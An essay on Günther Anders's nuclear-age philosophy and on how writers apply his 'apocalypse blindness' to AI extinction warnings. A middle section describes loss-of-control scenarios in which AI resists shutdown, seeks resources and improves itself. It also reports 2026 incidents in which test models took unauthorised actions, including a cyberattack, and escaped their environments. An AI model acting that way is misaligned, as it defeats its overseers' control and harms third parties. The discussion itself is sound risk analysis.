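# Günther Anders on the Atomic Bomb and Today's Warnings of Extinction by AI

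## Günther Anders, his writings on the bomb, and the warnings about AI

Günther Anders (1902–1992) was a German-born philosopher of technology and an early leader of the movement against nuclear weapons in Europe. He argued that human beings had become able to end humanity but could not imagine that end. He called the resulting failure apocalypse blindness, meaning that people can know the facts about the danger and still not perceive it, feel it or act on it. Anders developed this idea while thinking about the hydrogen bomb. Since 2023, the heads of several artificial intelligence companies and many of their researchers have said publicly that AI could cause human extinction, and some writers have returned to Anders to make sense of these statements.

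### Life

Anders was born Günther Stern in the German city of Breslau (now Wrocław, Poland), to an assimilated Jewish family. His parents, Clara and William Stern, were psychologists, and William is still remembered for his work on the intelligence quotient. Enzo Traverso writes in Historical Materialism that William gave up a professorship because it required him to convert to Protestantism. Anders studied in Hamburg, Freiburg and Marburg, according to *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*. His teachers included Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology (an approach to philosophy that starts from how things appear in experience), and Husserl's most famous pupil, Martin Heidegger. He completed his doctorate under Husserl in 1923. In 1929 he married Hannah Arendt, whom he had met in Heidegger's seminar and who later became far better known than he did.

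Anders never had a university career. According to the historian Harold Marcuse (2000), in *Günther Anders Page*, the philosopher Theodor Adorno rejected his habilitation, the second thesis that German universities expected of future professors, and Anders turned to journalism. A Berlin editor who had too many writers called Stern, his original surname, suggested that he name himself something different, so he chose *Anders*, which is German for "different".

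Anders fled to Paris after the Reichstag fire of February 1933 and moved on to the United States in 1936. He spent fourteen years in exile there, according to Dawsey's *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence* (2026). He wrote for a German-language newspaper, lectured for a time at the New School in New York and worked at menial jobs, including one in a Hollywood warehouse of historical costumes. He and Arendt divorced in 1937, and he later said she had found his pessimism "hard to bear". In 1950 he returned to Europe and settled for the rest of his life in Vienna, the home city of his second wife, the writer Elisabeth Freundlich.

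Anders heard about Hiroshima on the radio on 6 August 1945, and for years he could write nothing about it. He told the story in a 1982 introduction, part of which the website Aphelis reproduces in French. He felt an absolute duty to find words for the event, because he believed people cannot understand, or even properly perceive, what they cannot put into words. He managed a first attempt only in 1952 or 1953. It was little more than a confession that he could not imagine what had been done, and he at once corrected "my" inability to "our" inability. A few days later he concluded that a second Hiroshima was likely, precisely because people's power to produce had outgrown their power to imagine. His later work rests on this idea. He came to call the distance between the two powers the Promethean gap, after the Titan of Greek myth who stole fire for mankind.

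Anders wrote down this memory about thirty years later, and it fits his finished theory suspiciously well. It is good evidence of how he wanted readers to take the theory, but weaker evidence of what he was thinking in the late 1940s. The silence he describes is at least consistent with his publication record, since his first major text on the bomb dates from 1956.

By then he was also an activist. Marcuse credits him and the writer Robert Jungk with founding the anti-nuclear movement in 1954. In 1967 he sat on the Russell Tribunal, a private court that publicised American atrocities in Vietnam. In the 1980s he caused a scandal in the West German peace movement by defending violence against governments that he thought were endangering everyone.

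### The nuclear writings in order

Anders returned to the bomb for three decades, and his texts on it overlap a good deal. These are the ones that matter most here:

- **1956, the H-bomb essay.** Its German title means "On the Bomb and the Roots of Our Apocalypse Blindness", and it is the long closing essay of his main book, *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (*The Obsolescence of the Human*). The American magazine *Dissent* printed an excerpt that spring as "Reflections on the H Bomb".
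- **1957, the Commandments.** "Commandments in the Atomic Age" appeared in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* on 13 or 14 July (the sources disagree) and turned the diagnosis into rules for daily conduct.
- **1958, the journey to Japan.** Anders attended an international congress against nuclear weapons in Tokyo, and in 1959 he published his diary from Hiroshima and Nagasaki as *Der Mann auf der Brücke* (*The Man on the Bridge*).
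- **1959, "Theses for the Atomic Age".** This short text, in English from 1962, covers some of the same ground as the Commandments, but it is a separate essay.
- **1959–1961, the Eatherly letters.** Anders corresponded with Claude Eatherly, an American airman who had piloted a support plane on the Hiroshima mission; the English edition, *Burning Conscience*, has a preface by Bertrand Russell.
- **1982, *Hiroshima ist überall* (*Hiroshima Is Everywhere*).** The volume collects the diary, the letters and a 1964 speech on the dead of three world wars, and opens with the introduction about his years of silence.

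The Commandments and the letters have been available in English since the early 1960s, but the H-bomb essay, which contains the actual argument, was available mainly as the ten pages in *Dissent*. The University of Minnesota Press published the first full translation of the 1956 book, by Christopher John Müller, only in December 2025 (publisher's announcement in Progressive Geographies, *Günther Anders, The Obsolescence of the Human*, 2025). It covers only the first volume. Anders published a second in 1980 and never finished a third.

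This helps to explain why English-speaking readers long knew him, if at all, through other people. The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024) still introduces him as Arendt's first husband, Walter Benjamin's second cousin and Herbert Marcuse's roommate before discussing his philosophy. Dawsey thinks that time has largely passed, and Brewer (2026), in *Apocalypse-Blindness and Insight*, reports that philosophers who work on extinction and existential risk are now rediscovering him. (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential.) Dawsey admires Anders but cautions that new readers can't simply take his relevance for granted, since the technologies he knew were early television, the first computers and the bomb.

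### What an AI extinction warning is

An AI extinction warning is a public statement that advanced AI could kill all or nearly all human beings. The best-known example is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation. It says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability, date or explanation of how extinction would happen. The organisers kept it short so that people who disagreed about much else could sign it and see how many others took the danger seriously.

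The statement made news because of who signed it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern neural networks. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who run three of the companies that build the most capable systems, also signed, as did Angela Kane, a former United Nations High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. Meta's leaders did not sign. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) extended the statement's comparison with the bomb by quoting J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In it, the organisation's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for the kind of conversation that nuclear scientists had held before the bomb existed.

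More recent warnings are blunter. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He said the people who build AI earnestly believe that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His resignation differed from earlier ones in how colleagues who had stayed responded. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims match what its developers intend. Hubinger added that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any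 human.

Some people suspect such warnings are advertising, since a product that might end the world must be powerful. Coxon's case fits that suspicion badly because, according to Constantin (2026) in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, he left two months before he would have gained full rights to his Anthropic shares. This does not make the forecast correct, and a senior Pentagon official dismissed it within days.

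### The scenario behind the warnings

Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's centre for AI standards, also gave a warning that week. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Loss of control is the usual name for what these researchers fear, and it does not require a machine that hates people.

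The argument starts from how companies make AI models. Engineers train a model and reward it when it behaves as they want, rather than writing its aims into it line by line. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, says that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", so a system may come out of training with an aim slightly different from the intended one. This hardly matters in a weak system, but it might in a very capable one, because having more resources, having more freedom of action, and not being switched off are useful for almost any aim. A system that plans well could therefore pursue these things and treat human interference as an obstacle.

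The standard example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's machine, which is told to make as many paper clips as possible and goes to extraordinary lengths to find raw material. Eisikovits (2023), in *The ‘existential danger’ from AI isn’t like an atomic bomb*, describes a more everyday version, in which an AI has to get a table at a popular restaurant and shuts down the phone network and the traffic lights to keep other diners away. Coxon himself worries about speed. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports him telling CNN that present models frighten him less than the prospect of AI making itself more intelligent. If each generation of systems helps to build the next, their abilities could grow faster than people can check them. In the worst case, people notice too late, cannot stop the system, and die because they are in its way or because it has taken the resources they need to live.

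How much of this has anyone shown? Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, take the chain apart and insist that each link needs its own evidence. They express the central worry as a difference that changes over time:

*G(t) = C*<sub>AI</sub>*(t) − C*<sub>control</sub>*(t)*

Here the first term stands for what AI systems can do that has serious consequences, and the second for the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, watch and stop them. The danger is that the first grows faster than the second. Nobody has an agreed scale for either quantity, as they concede, so the formula is shorthand and yields no probability. (It is also a different gap from the one Anders had in mind, which lies between what people can make and what they can imagine, feel and answer for.)

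Sienicki and Sienicki also separate three outcomes that are often conflated in warnings. In extinction, everyone is dead. In irreversible collapse, some people survive, but humanity has lost the means to rebuild civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people may live in comfort, but they have no say over the future and no way of regaining it. Extinction is the hardest to establish, because people live all over the planet in very different conditions, and anyone who warns of it has to explain why no group would survive.

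There is now some evidence for the early steps in the argument that AI could cause human extinction. Nolan reports that during internal tests in 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions in the outside world, including a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both developers took steps to pause training while they investigated. So AI systems can already exceed their instructions and escape their test environments. The later steps, from an escaped system to everyone's death, are still supported only by argument.

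### Three views of the comparison

Robert Bellafiore thinks Anders's diagnosis of the bomb also applies to AI. In Compact's *Günther Anders, the Philosopher at the End of the World*, he writes that most observers find it absurd when employees of AI companies announce that their own products threaten humanity, but that Anders would have found it unsurprising, because people can again make more than they can imagine. Political Theology's *Technological Totalitarianism* makes the weaker claim that Anders is a perceptive guide to the AI era in general, which one can accept while thinking the extinction scenario far-fetched.

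Others hold that the two cases differ too much. Eisikovits, a philosopher in Boston, objected to the 2023 statement within weeks, without reference to Anders. He pointed out that nuclear weapons had probably killed more than 200,000 people in two cities and had brought the world close to annihilation in 1962, while AI was nowhere near able to do such damage and the paper-clip story was science fiction. He relied partly on the fact that the AI of 2023 carried out narrow tasks and could not plan, which is no longer true of AI. But the rest of his objection still holds, because Anders wrote about a weapon that had already destroyed two cities, and nobody has seen an AI catastrophe.

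The remaining view applies the diagnosis of blindness to the people who issue the warnings, most of whom go on doing work that they say may kill everyone. When an Anthropic employee endorsed Coxon's message in a "personal capacity", Zeteo's writers asked whether she did not bear some personal responsibility too. Bellafiore, whose essay supplies material for both this view and the first, likens the engineer who releases a dangerous model to the airman for whom Hiroshima was one more flight. Anders never meant ignorance by blindness. On his account, a person can have the figure right and still be blind if it changes nothing in what he feels or does. This answers the obvious objection that blindness is the wrong word for somebody who puts the danger at more than 10 percent and says so in public.

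## Anders's diagnosis that people can cause an end they cannot imagine

The H-bomb essay in *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (Anders, 1956) starts from the puzzle that hardly anybody seemed afraid of the hydrogen bomb, although by then anybody who read a newspaper knew roughly what it could do. Anders reports that he looked for fear of the bomb and found less than an influenza epidemic would cause. Albert Einstein had warned in print that general annihilation was coming into view at the end of the road, and readers did nothing. Although writers of the time often called it an "age of anxiety", Anders thought people had lost the ability to be anxious.

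Anders warns his readers that he will exaggerate, and he defends this as a method. He says a writer has to overstate the bomb by about as much as everyone else understates it, just as a microscope enlarges what the naked eye cannot see. So not every sentence should be taken at face value. For example, he is exaggerating when he calls the people of his time "Titans" and a new species, and his argument doesn't depend on the exaggeration.

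### Three chapters of history

Anders, in *Reflections on the H Bomb*, divides all history into three chapters and gives each a caption:

1. All men are mortal.
2. All men are exterminable.
3. Mankind as a whole is exterminable.

The first caption applied while people could expect to die of age or illness. The second came with the Second World War and the extermination camps, where being killed was the normal way to die. Anders writes that "the model for our finitude was Abel, not Adam", since Abel was killed by his brother. The third came with the atomic bomb.

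The change is one of logic as well as scale. Being able to kill any given person does not imply being able to kill everybody, just as any runner may win a race but not all of them can. Earlier disasters destroyed cities, empires and whole cultures, but in Anders's words there had always been a Noah to survive them. He thinks moral philosophers had taken this for granted when they asked how people should treat one another. Now they also had to ask whether people would continue to exist.

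The essay is weaker on the factual claim behind the third caption. Anders relies on Einstein's authority and on what he describes as agreement among all the experts that the existing bombs could already end the world, but in 1956 this was a judgement about a war nobody had fought. He also allows that some people might survive, contaminated and with no history left to make, so his "end" covers irreversible collapse as well as extinction. Most of his argument works equally well for either, although his claim about the past depends on extinction.

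### What extinction would do to the past

People have always known they would die, but they expected humanity to go on. Anders thinks this made death bearable and fame worth wanting. He compares famous men to passengers in the *Arabian Nights* who enjoy the highest reputation on board a ship that nobody on land has heard of. Their fame was worth little, but it was worth something while the ship sailed. If humanity ended, nobody would be left to remember any struggle, love or sacrifice, and the dead would "die a second time". Anders thinks the words of Ecclesiastes, that there is nothing new under the sun, would be replaced by a bleaker sentence, "Nothing ever was", which nobody would be there to write down.

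Taken literally, this is wrong, because Anders confuses being real with being remembered. If Caesar crossed the Rubicon, then he crossed it, whether or not anyone is alive to know. Anders asks how something that merely had been would differ from something that had never been, and the difference is that the first happened.

The objection does not refute the weaker claim that much of what people do makes sense to them only because they expect others to come after them. Someone who plants a forest, works on a cure or dies for a cause is counting on successors, and extinction would make those efforts futile even though they took place. On this reading, extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths it involves, because it also ruins work that earlier generations left for others to finish.

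### The Promethean gap

Anders's main explanation for the calm is the Promethean gap. In his German text he names several versions of it: between making and imagining, between doing and feeling, between knowledge and conscience, and between the machine and the human body. The last belongs to what he calls Promethean shame, people's feeling of inferiority to their machines. Marxists had already noticed that ideas lag behind economic conditions, but he regards that lag as one case of a much wider gap.

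The gap exists because each human faculty has its own limits. In Müller's translation, which Dawsey quotes, the faculties differ in their "holding capacities" and in how far they can stretch. On Anders's account, people can extend what they make more or less at will, but their capacity to feel hardly stretches at all. Schraube (2005) explains in *Torturing Things Until They Confess* that production can build on what people have made before, while imagination and emotion stay comparatively static.

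Anders illustrates this with numbers. He says a person can repent of killing one human being and can perhaps imagine ten dead, but can kill tens of thousands without difficulty, and killing more is only a technical matter. The figures are not measurements, and Anders is careless with them. In his introduction, he writes of bombing hundreds of thousands, but when he quotes himself 250 pages later, the number is thousands.

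He gives no formula, but the idea is easy to write down. If *n* is the number of people killed and *c* is the capacity of a faculty, then the number of victims that the faculty can take in is

*r(n) = min(n, c)*

that is, whichever of the two is smaller. With his figures, *c* is 10 for imagination and 1 for remorse. The last row of the table uses the world population of 1956, about 2.8 billion.

| People killed | Victims imagined | Victims repented | Share of victims imagined |
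|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 100% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 2.8 billion | 10 | 1 | about 0.0000004% |

Someone who kills one person can imagine what he has done, and Anders thinks this match between acting and imagining is the basis of what we call humanity. Beyond ten victims, nothing in the killer's mind changes as the number rises, so destroying a city and destroying the species seem the same to him.

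The table shows a response that levels off, but Anders often makes the stronger claim that it falls to zero. He writes that people have scruples about murdering one man, fewer about shooting a hundred, and none about bombing a city out of existence. He never separates the two claims, though they need different evidence. If the response only leveled off, the bomber would still feel as much horror as one murder causes, which ought to be enough to stop most people, so a complete lack of feeling must have another cause.

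Anders argues that the gap between what people can do and what they can imagine differs from the familiar one between abstract thought and the senses, because destroying a city is a deed, not an abstraction, and imagining its destruction is not perception. He also denies that the gap is a defect in itself. The faculties have different jobs, and it would probably be a biological disadvantage if all of them reached equally far. The trouble begins when they are so far apart that they no longer concern the same things. He gives the example of a bomber pilot who, when an interviewer asked what he had been thinking about during his flight, said he couldn't stop thinking about the $175 he still owed on his refrigerator. A darker example is the extermination camp guard who was also a good father. Older moral conflicts, such as duty against inclination, were at least fought within one person, but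 the guard had no such inner conflict.

This is why people can know what a nuclear war would do without grasping it. Anders suspects that they sometimes say "I know, I know" to avoid knowing any more. He later turned this idea into a fable, which Schraube retells. A Mrs Glü looks down from a high tower and sees a truck run over her son, both looking as small as toys. She refuses to go down the stairs, because down there she would despair. She knows what happened, but the distance keeps her from grasping it. She also chooses to keep that distance, which an explanation based only on people's capacities leaves out.

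Anders thinks neither expertise nor high office helps people overcome the gap between what they can cause and what they can imagine. "Nobody is immune", he writes in Müller's translation, and in the German text he writes that the president grasps the danger no better than the miner. He concludes that power over the apocalypse is always in the hands of incompetent people.

### A weapon that is not a means

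According to Anders, those who control the bomb also make the mistake of thinking of it as a means. A means serves an end and is used up in reaching it. But the smallest effect of a hydrogen war would be larger than any political or military aim, and the war would probably leave nobody in a position to have aims. Anders writes that one cannot improve on "dead", and he tells of an official whose job was to raise the explosive power of the bomb every day. The official goes mad when he realises that each improvement produces only the same end of the world.

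He applies the same reasoning to weapons tests. A test is supposed to be closed off from the world, but fallout had made the laboratory as large as the globe. Aikichi Kuboyama, a Japanese fisherman, died in 1954 after an American test contaminated his boat about 130 kilometres away, and his death was real even though the explosion was called a test.

This is persuasive about exploding the bombs but much less so about owning them. Anders says that the United States had used its monopoly as a *Druckmittel*, a means of pressure, and the German word contains *Mittel* (means), the term he refuses to apply to the bomb. He replies that the bomb cannot be aimed. Because it threatens everyone, including its owner's population, he calls it blackmail in the form of a thing, and he says that whoever holds it also blackmails himself. That may be so, but governments that believed the threat kept the peace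 had found a use for the weapon that did not require them to be blind.

### Why the larger deed meets the weaker inhibition

People usually hold back from doing harm because they can picture what will follow. Anders argues that this inhibition fails when they can't picture it. Murdering one person is therefore "far more difficult" than dropping a bomb that kills countless people, because the bombing is too large to imagine. Most of us would shake hands with the man who dropped the bomb but not with the murderer. Anders calls the result a "truly infernal innocence".

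Anders also applies this to the Nazi exterminations, and says that people could carry them out precisely because they were monstrous. He insists in a footnote that he is not excusing German crimes. He was right to worry that his argument could be used that way. Anna Pollmann notes in the German weekly *Jungle World* that the Promethean gap lent itself in Germany to warding off guilt. People could feel less responsible for what had happened if they believed that nobody could have imagined it.

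Anders's diagnosis also faces a historical objection. German units shot more than a million Jews at close range, and many of the killers saw their victims one at a time, so they did not need to imagine them. Hatred, obedience and habit can evidently overcome the inhibition against killing even when distance and numbers have not weakened it. Anders describes one way in which conscience fails, but he writes as though it explained the whole crime.

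### Co-agents

Anders also offers a second explanation, based on how people work. He points out that if someone exploded the bomb, the explosion would come at the end of a long chain of orders, calculations, deliveries and repairs. Each person in the chain does something, but no single step is decisive, and in the end nobody has done "it". He calls these people co-agents. Some are cogs in a large mechanism, while others merely trigger an effect that the rest have prepared "to the extent of 99 per cent". He says traditional ethics has no category for either.

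A co-agent is dangerous because he can be thoroughly conscientious while seeing only his own step, which he does well. When an organisation runs smoothly, people begin to judge it by how smoothly it runs and stop asking what it produces. Anders has a proverb for this from Molussia, a country he invented: dirt divided by a thousand is clean. He also compares complex organisations to electrical resistances, because moral energy that goes in at one end is lost before it reaches the other. Accusing such a worker of having no conscience would be as pointless as accusing a hand of cowardice, since a hand is not capable of bravery.

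A co-agent may not know what he is helping to do, and information could cure that ignorance. The Promethean gap is a different failure, because people in it already have the information, as the readers who ignored Einstein did. Anders treats the two failures as parts of one condition. Schraube distinguishes them, attributing the gap partly to limited human faculties and partly to modern work, in which hardly any worker can picture the final product.

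### Electronic oracles

In the essay's most prophetic-sounding passage, Anders argues that calculating machines, which he calls "electronic oracles", take over what is left of responsibility. People hand a decision to the machine, regard its answer as objective, and disown the decision. Responsibility becomes a mere response, and what one ought or ought not to do becomes a correct or incorrect chess move.

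Anders objects to the arithmetic as well as the attitude. A machine can weigh gains against losses only if each has a number. Once somebody enters the survival of humanity as a finite number, some gain can outweigh it. Suppose a planner puts the loss of everyone at a million units and the chance of it at one in a thousand. The expected loss is then a thousand units, and any policy worth more than that counts as reasonable. Anders says this method has destroyed us before anyone drops a bomb.

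He tells a similar story elsewhere in the book about General Douglas MacArthur, the United Nations commander in the Korean War, and a computer used to calculate whether the United States should intervene. As *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* recounts it, the computer could process only what people could quantify, so dead people and ruined countries were entered as profit and loss.

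If the loss of humanity counts as infinite, however, the calculation rules out any act with the slightest chance of causing it, and it can't help a government that has to choose between two dangerous courses. Anders thought that once the machine had started, its operators would forget to ask whether the goal was worth reaching, whatever figure was used for the losses, so he wasn't looking for a better calculation. He feared that people would stop thinking once they had been given an answer. Nothing in the passage suggests a machine with aims of its own.

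### Belief in progress

Anders also looks for historical causes. He observes that people once panicked over omens, but when the end became technically possible, there was no panic outside a circle of scientists. He blames the belief in progress. In his view, someone who thinks history improves by itself cannot expect a bad end, because he believes that history has no end and that bad things are only things that have not got better yet. Anders adds that even people who have given up on progress still face the future as though it would take care of itself.

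Anders saw the same habit in how people treated death. American undertakers made up corpses to look alive, and cemeteries advertised themselves like holiday resorts. He did not expect people who could not face their own deaths to be able to face the death of humanity.

Anders argues that belief in progress also shortens people's view of the future, because those who expect things to improve on their own see no need to look far ahead. Yet their actions can have effects further in the future than they can see. In 1956, the year 1967 felt like the future but 2500 did not, and people did not think of those who would live then as their great-grandchildren, even though radioactive fallout from 1956 might reach them.

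As intellectual history, this is suggestive but largely unsupported. Anders also mentions a simpler cause, which may explain more of what he saw. The bomb appeared in the same weeks that millions of people could, for the first time in years, go to bed without fear of an air raid or the police. They had only just stopped being afraid, so it was a bad time to ask them to be afraid again.

### How Anders can know what is missing

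If nobody can imagine the end, Anders can't either, so it is hard to see how he knows that anyone's picture of it falls short. One of his own stories, retold by Bolin (2024) in *Unworldliness*, makes this problem harder. An evil gnome "cures" a blind man by making him unaware that he is blind. If people were in that state, no one could write an essay about it.

Part of the answer is that people can notice a shortfall without seeing what is missing. A person can know that 100,000 is ten thousand times ten and notice that he feels the same about both numbers. Anders describes people who try to be properly afraid, fail, and are more shocked by the failure than by the danger. Another of his newspaper cases is a bomber pilot who tried after the war to take in what he had done and withdrew to a monastery. A year later he was saying "I still don't get it". He was blind in Anders's sense and knew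 it. The gnome's victim is therefore an exaggeration, because the diagnosis is possible only if the blindness is partial.

Anders also has a more philosophical reply. In his German text he admits that investigating something that does not exist is absurd, because the list of missing things is endless. The search makes sense only if the missing thing ought to be there. He therefore calls his inquiry "moralistic epistemology", a theory of knowledge that starts from what people have a duty to grasp. How much fear people ought to feel depends on the danger. A threat to everyone calls for more fear than influenza does, and people can recognize this even if they cannot feel that fear.

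That answers the logical objection but leaves an empirical one, which is that people may be calm for reasons other than blindness. They may think war unlikely, trust deterrence, or see nothing useful to do. Anders does not ask them which it is. Schraube makes this criticism of his work in general. When Anders wonders why Japanese men spend their days at pachinko machines, he writes "Let's ask the man himself", and then goes straight to his own theory. With the bomb, he even discounts evidence against his view. He acknowledges that there were organised mass protests against nuclear weapons, but says they do not show that millions of people were afraid. He may be right, but if he counts indifference as evidence of blindness and does not count protest as evidence against it, it is hard to say what would prove him wrong.

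The diagnosis is safer when he applies it to one person at a time, and to somebody who admits the danger.

### Whether the gap is fixed

Anders says it is "an open question" whether people can enlarge their power to imagine and feel. If the limit is fixed and people accept it, there is no hope. He thinks a moralist must still demand that people try, since only trying can settle the question, and he later made the training of moral imagination a duty. He says almost nothing about how to do it, except that one can set oneself the task and call on one's lazy imagination to come out. He says he cannot put into words what happens after that.

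Anders's own work is divided on how far human beings can change. When young, he held that they have no fixed nature. Grelz (2025), in *Are We Creating a "World Without Us"?*, quotes him as writing that "artificiality is the nature of man and his essence is instability". In 1956, however, he describes man as a definite physical type who can redesign the stage of history far more freely than he can change himself as an actor on it. If the later view is right, we may be unable to cope with the world we have built.

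The best evidence for change comes from his chapter on progress, although he does not use it for this purpose. He says that people once learned from the expectation of hell a fear greater than anything modern people feel, even under bombing, and that they unlearned it through the belief in progress. If so, the capacity for fear has changed over time, and biology has not fixed it at its present level. But a medieval Christian who feared hell was afraid mainly for his own soul. His fear shows that people can dread something they have never experienced, but not that they can feel for a hundred thousand strangers.

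The experiment Anders proposes could show that the limit on imagination can move, but it could not show that the limit is fixed, because a failure would mean only that one attempt had failed. It is also unclear what would count as success. On his figures, somebody who trained himself to imagine twenty deaths instead of ten would still fail to imagine 99.98 percent of a hundred thousand.

Anders could have asked for something more modest than closing the gap. A person needs only enough horror to refuse to drop a bomb, not horror in proportion to its victims, and the clear thought of one burned child may provide it. Anders grants everybody the capacity for that much feeling. The practical task would then be to make people apply the feeling they already have to the deeds they take part in, as people have sometimes done.

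### Imagination or institutions

The last objection is that Anders is wrong to blame a failure of imagination. Nations built bombs because they had enemies, because generals and manufacturers had careers and contracts, and because no authority could make both sides stop. On this view, a more vivid imagination would change very little. Marxist critics in particular complain that Anders leaves out capital and class by describing a gap shared by all human beings.

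Anders was less naive about this than the objection supposes. His German text rejects the phrase "the suicide of humanity" because it gives an alibi to the people who make and control the weapons. Most people never wanted the bomb. He says that some people are guilty, and that now everyone knows what the bomb means, those who keep quiet are joining them. He also says that the managers of a society devoted to producing means have an interest in keeping people blind to the danger. Such a society cannot let anyone question what a product is for, since one successful objection would invite others. So its managers play the bomb down and call those who warn against it traitors.

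Anders still distrusted institutional solutions. Grelz contrasts him with the philosopher Karl Jaspers, who gave a radio lecture on the bomb in the same year and placed his hopes in reason and in political principles for securing world peace. On her reading, Anders feared that a new order imposed from above would take decisions even further out of people's control and widen the gap. The section on co-agents gives this fear some support, because people stop asking what they are doing when they work in a well-run organisation, and a new authority for controlling the bomb would be another organisation.

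But institutions can also protect people who cannot imagine the danger. A fire code works whether or not the builder can picture a burning family, because someone inspects the stairs. A treaty limiting weapons could work the same way, without requiring the president or the miner to grasp the apocalypse. Anders's best reply is that somebody must first want the treaty enough to accept its drawbacks, and must still want it when breaking it would be convenient. But a small number of determined people may be enough for that, while his argument assumes that nearly everyone must change.

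## The Commandments of 1957 and the objections to them

In July 1957, a year after the H-bomb essay, Anders turned his diagnosis into instructions in *Commandments in the Atomic Age*. He addresses a single reader as "you" and tells him what to think from the moment he wakes up. The demands are unnumbered, and there aren't exactly ten. Anders gives a reason for nearly every one, so a reader can accept some and reject others.

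He used the form twice more. In February 1959 he taught a two-day seminar on the moral problems of the atomic age at the Free University of Berlin, and his students asked him for a text to discuss. According to the editor's note in *Tesis para la Era Atómica*, a Spanish translation, he gave them the "Theses for the Atomic Age" for debate only. He delivered a third series as a speech in 1986, after the reactor accident at Chernobyl. In the speech, published in English as *Ten theses on Chernobyl*, Anders remarked that the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* had accepted the first series but no longer got involved in that kind of thing.

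### What to think on waking

Anders says that the first thought of the day should be "Atom". People start their routine assuming that the world around them is stable, and he wants them to correct this mistake before habit takes over, because humanity as a whole is now "killable". Munster and Sylvest, who study international politics, write that he pondered "the grotesque human ability to live with a monstrous and suicidal weapon", and the morning thought is an attempt to disturb that ability. Anders doesn't consider that the thought might become a habit too, and that someone who has repeated it every morning for a year may feel little at the word.

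The second thought is that the possible end of the world is our own work, "but we know not what we are doing". This echoes Jesus's words about his executioners, whose ignorance was a reason to forgive them. Anders also says that nobody is to blame for the gap between making and imagining, not even the rulers, who are as incompetent as everyone else. But he does not let anyone use this as an excuse. He wants people to admit their limits so that they become frightened of them and try to overcome them. Their task is to forcibly widen their moral imagination until they can grasp what they are doing and "accept or reject it". Anders surprisingly allows for acceptance, evidently because he thinks that people who have not imagined a nuclear war have not decided anything about it, even if they have voted for the weapons.

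He then tells readers to widen their sense of time. Communist governments planned the future and so already treated it as part of the present. Western governments did not plan it but were affecting it anyway, since fallout might harm children not yet born. Anders says it makes no moral difference whether anyone intends this effect. Because people know about it, they commit "criminal negligence" if they carry on as though they did not. The legal term fits because negligence depends on what a person knew or should have known, and by 1957 newspapers were reporting on fallout.

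### The courage to be afraid

Anders next tells his reader not to be a coward, by which he means that the reader should have the courage to be afraid and force himself to feel as much fear as the danger deserves. He repeats from the H-bomb essay that people live in an age of inability to fear, and adds a new cause, the "competence-craze". People have learned from the division of labour that every problem belongs to some department. Because they are not permitted to meddle in the department that handles the bomb, they conclude that they do not need to, and that somebody else is being afraid on their behalf.

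In the "Theses" he went further and told people to frighten others as well. "Frighten thy neighbour as thyself", he wrote, adapting the biblical command to love one's neighbour. People who quote the slogan often leave out the qualification he gave in the same passage. The fear must be fearless, meaning that those who feel it ignore mockery, and it must drive them into the streets and not into a corner. It must also be loving, a fear for the world and not only of what might happen to oneself. Lebenshaus Alb (2009), a German peace group, quoted the slogan at an exhibition on Hiroshima but assured visitors that it did not want to paralyse them with fear.

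The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who also campaigned against the bomb, disagreed with Anders about fear. Bousquet (2024) recounts in *Nuclear existentialism* that Russell called for the "conquest of fear" because he thought fear degrades people and leads them away from reason. Bousquet also doubts the appeal to fear, because terrified citizens who cannot change anything may well become fatalistic. He adds that nuclear strategists use fear too, since they promise safety through a permanent threat, so a frightened public might ask for more bombs.

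The qualification in the "Theses" partly answers this objection. Russell had in mind the fear of an enemy, which makes people cruel, whereas Anders asks for fear on behalf of everybody, including the enemy. But a writer who tells millions of people to frighten their neighbours cannot control which kind of fear they spread. Anders also offers no evidence that fear moves people to act.

### No clerics of the Apocalypse

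If everyone is equally unable to grasp the end of the world, no group can claim to be in charge of it. Anders tells the reader to say "It is our business" on waking, and he refuses to recognise any "clerics of the Apocalypse", people who treat decisions about the bomb as reserved for a select group. He thinks politicians and generals hold their posts by accident of the division of labour. He is angriest at the suggestion that ordinary people have no right even to be afraid, on the grounds that a conscience presupposes responsibility and the responsibility belongs to somebody else. He writes that everyone has the same right and duty to warn others.

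He says that recent events had made this topical but does not name them. He was probably thinking of a quarrel in West Germany that spring. In April 1957, eighteen of the country's leading nuclear physicists declared that they would take no part in making atomic weapons. The chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, had just described tactical atomic weapons as a further development of artillery, and he replied that the physicists lacked the knowledge needed to judge the matter. He thus treated even the people who understood the weapons best as speaking outside their field.

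But the quarrel also supports the view that expertise matters. The declaration made an impression because physicists had signed it, and they could say with authority that a "tactical" bomb might destroy a town. Parents in 1957 could not know whether milk contained radioactive strontium until a chemist had measured it. Anders himself relied on such experts. Two years later he wrote approvingly of nuclear scientists who knew what they were talking about when they spoke of the destruction of mankind.

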